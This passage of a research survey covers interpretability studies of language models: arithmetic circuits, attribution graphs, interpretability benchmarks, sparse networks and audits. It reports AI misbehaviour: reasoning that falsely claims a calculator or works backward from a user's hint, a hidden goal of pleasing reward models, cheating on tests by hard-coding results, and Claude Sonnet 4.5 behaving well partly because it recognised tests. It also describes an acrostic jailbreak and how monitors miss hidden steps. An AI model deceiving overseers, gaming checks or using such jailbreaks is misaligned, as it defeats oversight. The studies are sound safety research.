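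The earlier research still helped in finding the mechanism. Goodfire writes that its researchers would not have discovered it without knowing that language models represent numbers with Fourier features, and it cites Nanda and colleagues' work, among other research, for circular features. This is a traceable link from the toy networks to a study of a pretrained language model, though the task was still arithmetic with known answers.

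The study covers only one model, so Mistral may still use rotation. It also tests only counting forward, not questions such as "four months before July". The model does poorly with some wordings, and its accuracy on months fell to 19% when the researchers asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how the model converts 14 into February. It probably doesn't use a general method for finding remainders, because it did poorly when they asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. It may have learned a separate conversion for each kind of calendar question. That would fit the results for months, where accuracy was 68% for totals that wrap around once and 31% for totals that wrap around twice.

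### Representation and computation

The calendar circle does influence Llama's answers, but at a later layer than the addition. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a study by many of the same researchers, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama's activations around the circle at layer 28, ten layers after the addition. The answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. When they instead moved the activations in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and the model's outputs strayed almost three times as far from their normal range as they did around the circle.

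Even this smoothness depends on the layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made the same kind of change at layer 2, and the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early" on a day shifts its position towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", had effects of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Days are naturally separate, so circles for something continuous, such as colour, may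 behave differently.

The difference between what a model represents and what it computes with matters for safety because auditors are likely to notice the clearest structure first. If they found a feature that separates tests from real use, and changing it also changed the model's behaviour, they would have about as much evidence as Engels and colleagues had for the calendar circle. They could still miss the intermediate steps of the computation. In Llama, the intermediate result was a number that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. It was in a layer where probes could not find the calendar circle for the answer, so a monitor that checked only for that circle would have missed the addition.

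Feucht and colleagues found the hidden total because they had a good guess about what it was, and because plain sums let them make the model output it. Researchers who suspect a hidden step in deceptive behaviour would need an equally clear comparison task. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as subjects for future work. They note that nobody has yet tested whether the geometry of such concepts can be recovered from a model's behaviour, as they did for days and months.

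## One tracing method applied to addition and to hidden goals in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study arithmetic and safety-relevant behaviour. Most of their case studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how it adds 36 and 59, how it refuses harmful requests, and how it writes reasoning that doesn't match its calculation. They also traced a model that Marks et al. had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

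### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which interpretable features influenced which others as the model produced one particular output. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

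$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises many active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

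Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The output then matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms, and the graph has no edges leading into them.

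With attention fixed, a source feature $s$ affects a later feature $t$ by

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight that stays constant for that prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of these effects. If three connections contribute 5, 2 and −1, the input is 6, and the feature is active if 6 exceeds its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm prunes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

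The result is a hypothesis, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

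### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, as Nikankin and colleagues had done with neurons. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for sums near 92. A separate path handles the last digit. It contains a lookup feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (A further path, of medium precision, also contributes.)

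The lookup step is necessary because a feature can only add a contribution from each number and compare the total with a threshold. A feature that detected sums equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four numbers, so the total input over each pair of sums is the same, and the feature would also be active for at least one of the wrong sums. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, just as the toy networks needed products of waves.

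Interventions supported the view that the model computes the last digit and an estimate of the sum on separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disabled the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

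Other researchers found a similar mixture of size and remainder in open models. Some of Claude's features are roughly periodic, but others, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, aren't well described as waves.

The lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a period would end. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

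The model can also use a sum without stating it. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, it needs 9 as an intermediate result. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also contribute to the multiplication, together with features that respond to the form of the expression. Lindsey and colleagues did not establish how the model determines that a text requires addition, or which numbers to add.

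### The model's account of its own reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues had the model answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 contained the same estimating and lookup features as before. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

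The model's account is partly right, since it does combine 6 and 9 using something like a memorised table, but it doesn't match the mechanism on carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to 10 or more, whereas Claude still produced its estimate when the researchers disabled the path for the last digit. The answer of 98 is less informative, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1, so the school method would give 98 too. A carry could still happen in the error terms or in attention, so the evidence that the model estimates is stronger than the evidence that it never carries.

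The mismatch was visible in arithmetic because each step of the school method implies something specific about the calculation, and the researchers could check each feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody has a comparable list of implied steps for a model's explanation that it recommended a medicine out of concern about side effects.

Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of such reasoning, again using mathematics. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 and actually worked out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph contained no evidence of a real calculation.

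In the third example, the user said they had already worked out the problem and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8 (the correct value, in radians, is about 0.755), and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a false hint did not change the result.

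This is much closer to a safety problem, because the model presented reasoning that supported the user's answer as if it were an independent calculation. But the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and their graph did not show why the model attended to the hint.

Later models have made such mismatches more worrying. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6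 Sol. Both findings mean that reading these models' reasoning is a weaker check, though neither shows that the models deceive people more often.

### Refusals and a jailbreak

Haiku would write an advertisement for bleach or ammonia but refused to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually began with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I". To look for a general mechanism, they also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused.

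Some features respond to a particular danger, such as a backdoor in software, and feed others that respond to harmful requests in general. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about particular dangers during pretraining and that later training connects them to refusal.

The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asked the model to put the word together and explain how to make the thing it named. Haiku wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only after finishing a sentence. According to the graph, separate features contributed letters, and the model did not represent the whole word until it had written it. Even then, it did not connect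 the word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the model could refuse immediately.

The graph also suggested that the end of a sentence gave the model an opportunity to refuse, so the researchers asked for a reply without punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But when they suppressed the "new sentence" features, the model refused more directly only if attention patterns were held fixed. If the patterns could change, it kept complying. The crucial step therefore involved attention, which attribution graphs do not explain.

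### A model with a hidden goal

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks et al. trained a language model on documents about a fictional study that listed biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit listed biases that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

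Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the fictional documents but no examples of the biased behaviour. One feature was active almost exclusively in passages about the fictional study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as chats with an assistant, the feature was active in all of them. Without the chat format, it was active only for a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poetry. Five more features seemed related to the biases, though their meaning was less clear. Depending on the feature, they were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of the plain versions.

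The researchers then suppressed these features in three situations:

| Prompt | Biased behaviour | Normal | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem itself | about 48% | about 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient | Answers "chocolate" | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

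Training had included recommending chocolate and voting, but not the other two behaviours. In the soup example, the bias features had only a weak influence. Features for herbs and other ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly, so training had also created a direct link from ingredients to chocolate that didn't depend on the general goal.

The study's most direct evidence for safety is that the researchers connected a concealed goal to internal features and reduced the resulting behaviour by suppressing those features. But they already knew the goal, and training documents had described it explicitly, which made it easier to find a feature for it. In a separate exercise, Marks et al. asked teams to find the goal without being told what it was. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method could identify subtler goals that no training document describes.

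### How the two kinds of evidence compare

The arithmetic evidence is better mainly because the researchers could describe the features more exactly. A plot over 10,000 sums shows everything a feature does in two-digit addition. To label a refusal feature, people have to read examples of text that activate it and guess what they have in common. Ameisen and colleagues tried labeling addition features this way and made numerous mistakes. For example, they mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. They expected labels for the many gradations of refusal to be much less reliable.

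In the addition experiment, replacing one lookup feature with another changed the output from 1995 to 1998, which confirmed a prediction about a specific digit. In the hidden-goal experiment, suppressing the bias features made several biased behaviours rarer. This shows that the features contribute to those behaviours, but not what each feature represents. The behaviours would also become rarer if some of the features represented, say, adding an unrequested remark at the end of an answer.

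Neither group of graphs is complete. Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure completeness. The first measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features instead of error terms. The second, which is stricter, measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. A representative graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on the first and 0.61 on the second. They deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which leave out routine features such as those that indicate a mathematical problem. No figure therefore shows how much more complete the account of addition is than the account of the hidden goal.

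Some failures show how poorly the graphs can answer safety questions. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs failed differently on multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B. The graph linked this answer only to the letter B in the prompt and missed the step that identified 1945 as correct, which took place in attention.

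The graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss errors caused by a feature being switched off. For example, a model may produce a made-up answer because the feature that usually leads to an "I don't know" answer has been switched off. A researcher would have to suspect this in advance to include that feature in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only the successes. They did not give separate rates for arithmetic and safety prompts. They warn that in an audit the method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing should count as only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

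Ameisen and colleagues built the method on earlier transcoders, not on research on modular addition, and used addition as a test case. The contribution of the addition test was a warning about feature labels, which the researchers could give because they knew exactly what each addition feature did.

### Attribution graphs since 2025

Two months after the two papers, Anthropic released the method as software, *circuit-tracer*, for other researchers to use. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. The software builds graphs for models with publicly available weights, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test a hypothesis. It requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor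 for a model with two billion weights, and over 3,800 hours for one with nine billion. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, lists attribution graphs among the tools its researchers experimented with to investigate the model's behaviour in a pre-release assessment. The other tools included sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Using attribution graphs to assess a commercial model is a real application to safety. But they were a small part of the evidence, since the assessment also relied on thousands of transcripts, reviews of training data and outside testers.

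Researchers are still working on the gaps that the 2025 papers identified. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained transcoders for GPT-2's attention layers as well as its MLP layers, so that a graph can include why a model attends to a particular word. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) returned to a one-layer transformer to study a problem they had met in Haiku. Two features can have a strong weight between them even though they are never active together, which makes it hard to read a general algorithm from the weights. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Cammarata argues that researchers don't need a replacement model, because most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are, and that they should study the neurons directly.

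In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain models fully, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a newer tool, the J++ lens, which reads the concepts a model represents partway through its reasoning without tracing every connection between them.

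## Testing interpretability tools where the right answer is known

Researchers also use arithmetic to test interpretability tools. The disputes over modular addition showed that a false explanation can fit a network's behaviour, and researchers catch such explanations more easily when they know the right answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the kind of transcoder behind Anthropic's attribution graphs on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known circuit. The transcoder could represent a circuit of several successive steps as a sum of single steps. Its explanation still matched the model's behaviour, so only someone who knew the real circuit could tell that steps were missing. If a language model's answer depends on an earlier step that detects whether it is being tested, an explanation with this flaw could hide that step and make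 the answer seem to come directly from the prompt.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides standard tests for comparing interpretability methods on the same models and prompts. One task is adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, as in "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of additions and 88% of subtractions correctly. Other tasks include multiple-choice school science questions.

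One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. A method ranks the connections inside a model by importance. The researchers keep the top-ranked connections and give the rest the activations from a second prompt with a different answer. They then measure $m$, the lead in logits of the first prompt's answer over the second's. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

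where $\varnothing$ stands for the model with everything replaced. If the lead is 5 in the intact model, −5 with everything replaced and 3 with the circuit kept, the faithfulness is 0.8. The final score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of all sizes, so 0 is perfect.

The best methods were versions of attribution patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refinement called integrated gradients combines estimates from several points between the two prompts. These are some of the scores for Llama-3.1 8B:

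| Method | Arithmetic | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients on inputs | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients on activations | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The three methods are almost perfect on arithmetic, which therefore hardly distinguishes them. On the hard science questions, the simplest of them does best.

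These scores measure only whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. To check the connections, Mueller and colleagues trained one model to use a circuit they had chosen. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real connection above one outside the circuit, so guessing would score 0.5. Integrated gradients on activations scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, although it had been the best method for the same task in GPT-2. The researchers suggest they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

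### Looking for the carried one

The other half of the benchmark scores methods for finding a particular variable inside a model, which for addition is the carry. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one from the units to the tens, but 30 + 47 does not. Replacing only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second would change the answer from 42 to 32. Each method picks out part of the model's activation, and it succeeds if replacing that part with its value from the second sum changes the model's answer in this way.

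In Llama-3.1 8B, the swaps gave the expected answer this often:

| Part of the activation | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 54% | 65% |
| Selected plain coordinates | 47% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38% | 55% |
| The whole activation | 35% | 45% |

Distributed alignment search, the method that later located the addition in Llama's calendar questions, did best here and on the benchmark as a whole. It has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. Averaged over layers, sparse autoencoder features did worse in every comparison than the plain coordinates, the individual numbers in the residual stream that Mueller and colleagues call neurons. This is a poor result for a method meant to provide better units of analysis than those numbers. But the test concerns variables researchers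 have already named, and a main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal variables nobody has thought of.

Even the best method found only faint signs of a carry in Llama and did no better than chance in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable. Other research makes this plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of a sum separately from its last digit, and when Baeumel and colleagues transplanted the units digit in Llama 3, the carry did not move with it. A low score can therefore mean either that the tool is bad or that the researchers' hypothesis is wrong.

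High scores can also mislead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised the success rate in Llama from 58% to 70% for finding which country a city is in but made no difference for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can appear to find variables that the model does not contain.

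### Networks with most of their weights removed

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to explain, instead of improving the tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

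The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. None involves arithmetic, but each has an equally clear correct answer. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

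The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and classifies the list as nested if the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average. The complete network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because it covered examples that weren't used to find the explanation.

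Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar capability. In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

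To work around the compute required, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with mappings between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary network's prediction changed too. They suggested building a similar sparse counterpart for deception or refusal, but their experiments covered only Python code.

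*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on simple English sentences, then showed that the search for them can produce false explanations. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

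He also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. A circuit could get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The search used only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so both rules worked. When the genders were the same, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule, yet the search often found a circuit that used only that rule. Without the same-gender sentences, the wrong explanation would have looked as good as the right one. Drori blames the search algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

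Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task altogether. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary training text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule on new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

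$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0},$$

where the three values of $L$ are the model's loss with the weight restored by the rule, intact and removed. A good rule has a recovery close to 1, while restoring the weight everywhere else should achieve almost nothing. The researchers also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

On the study's strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. The percentages vary considerably with the language model that writes the rules, but the four models stay in the same order. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, so they are still far from a full explanation.

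Sparsity may not help everywhere. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed weights from trained image models, which made their circuits smaller but not consistently easier to interpret.

### Planted goals and habits

Auditors have to find a problem without knowing what it is, so researchers test whether they can by planting one in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that in the 2025 exercise by Marks et al., three of four teams found the goal of a model that secretly tried to please reward models. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

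Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They installed each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

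| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. None of these tools examines model activations. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary questioning.

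Tools that use the model's internals helped in only some cases. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

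Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped with some models. When the model opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by questioning alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features. It found the behaviour in 14 attempts with activation oracles, the language models that answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder gave the agent the right evidence, features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating.

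*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small additions that get a model to report behaviours it has learned. With them, the agent did better on the same AuditBench models than with any earlier tool.

Results on planted behaviours also depend on how researchers plant them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that many models with planted behaviours had lost some general abilities. In one group of 19 models, the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into words, revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

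Behaviour that nobody planted may be even harder to investigate. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviours from open models and tested which prompt changes removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether such a change would matter. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped in earlier audits, but none improved the agent's predictions. The study did not test steering or activation patching, and predicting the effect of a known change is a different task from discovering a hidden goal.

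### Whether arithmetic scores predict success in audits

No published study appears to have tested whether tools that do well on arithmetic also do well in audits. Sparse autoencoders are the only method with results on both Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and AuditBench, and they did poorly on both. But agreement on one method is little evidence that the two tests would agree on others, and the tests used different models.

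The best methods on arithmetic also need information that an auditor lacks. Distributed alignment search requires a hypothesis about which variable to look for, and attribution patching requires pairs of prompts with known, different answers. An auditor who could supply these for a hidden goal would already have a good idea of what the goal was. Even within Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the methods that scored highest on arithmetic did worse than others on difficult science questions.

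A fair comparison would use the same agent and the same base model for both tests. Researchers could plant an unusual calculation in Llama 3.3 70B, verify by intervention how the model performs it, and measure how much each tool helps the agent discover the method without a hint. They would then give the agent the same tools on the AuditBench models and compare how the tools rank in the two tests. With ten tools, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. A third test on a non-numerical task, such as closing quotation marks, would show whether arithmetic predicts audit results better than other simple tasks do. Researchers could then use Karvonen and colleagues' collection to check whether the same tools help with behaviour that nobody planted.

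## What safety teams use, and where those tools came from

In September 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used interpretability to investigate a suspiciously good test result. It had written 100 scenarios in which a model could misbehave in its own interest, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 never did. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

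### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being tested. They made four steering vectors from pairs of short texts. In one pair, the first text described the Assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as simply having a conversation with a user. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations at the last token of the two texts, the vector and the intervention are

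$$v = h_+ - h_-, \qquad h \rightarrow h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers applied the change at every token of the scenario and the answer.

The researchers took ten more vectors from sparse autoencoder features. Four of these features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content", became more active on misalignment tests as training went on. They found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. They chose the steering strengths by trial and error, because weak steering changes nothing and strong steering produces gibberish, and they discarded garbled answers.

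Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often. Some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Most of the vectors produced rates between 0 and 5%. On two other tests the effect was smaller or absent:

| Test | Mentions a test, unaltered | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, vectors suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
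| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

A strong push in any direction might damage a model's judgement, so the researchers also suppressed ten autoencoder features picked at random, at the same strength as the chosen ones. Mentions of tests fell by less than with the chosen features, and the model never misbehaved. This control matches the autoencoder features more closely than the vectors made from pairs of texts, because the researchers had not standardised the sizes of those vectors.

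In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With the testing vector suppressed, it finished its routine work and deleted them. Recognising a test may therefore affect what the model does even when its answer doesn't mention one. But the altered model also skipped its usual discussion of whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledged that the intervention might just have made it reason worse. The vectors might also have partly represented the model's ethical restraint, although nothing in the texts or feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour.

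Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was "partially conditioned" on recognising the tests. The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier version from the same training run, which misbehaved considerably more under the same interventions, sometimes more than Sonnet 4. Training had therefore also improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. The result doesn't imply that the model was scheming, since noticing a test might simply remind it of its principles.

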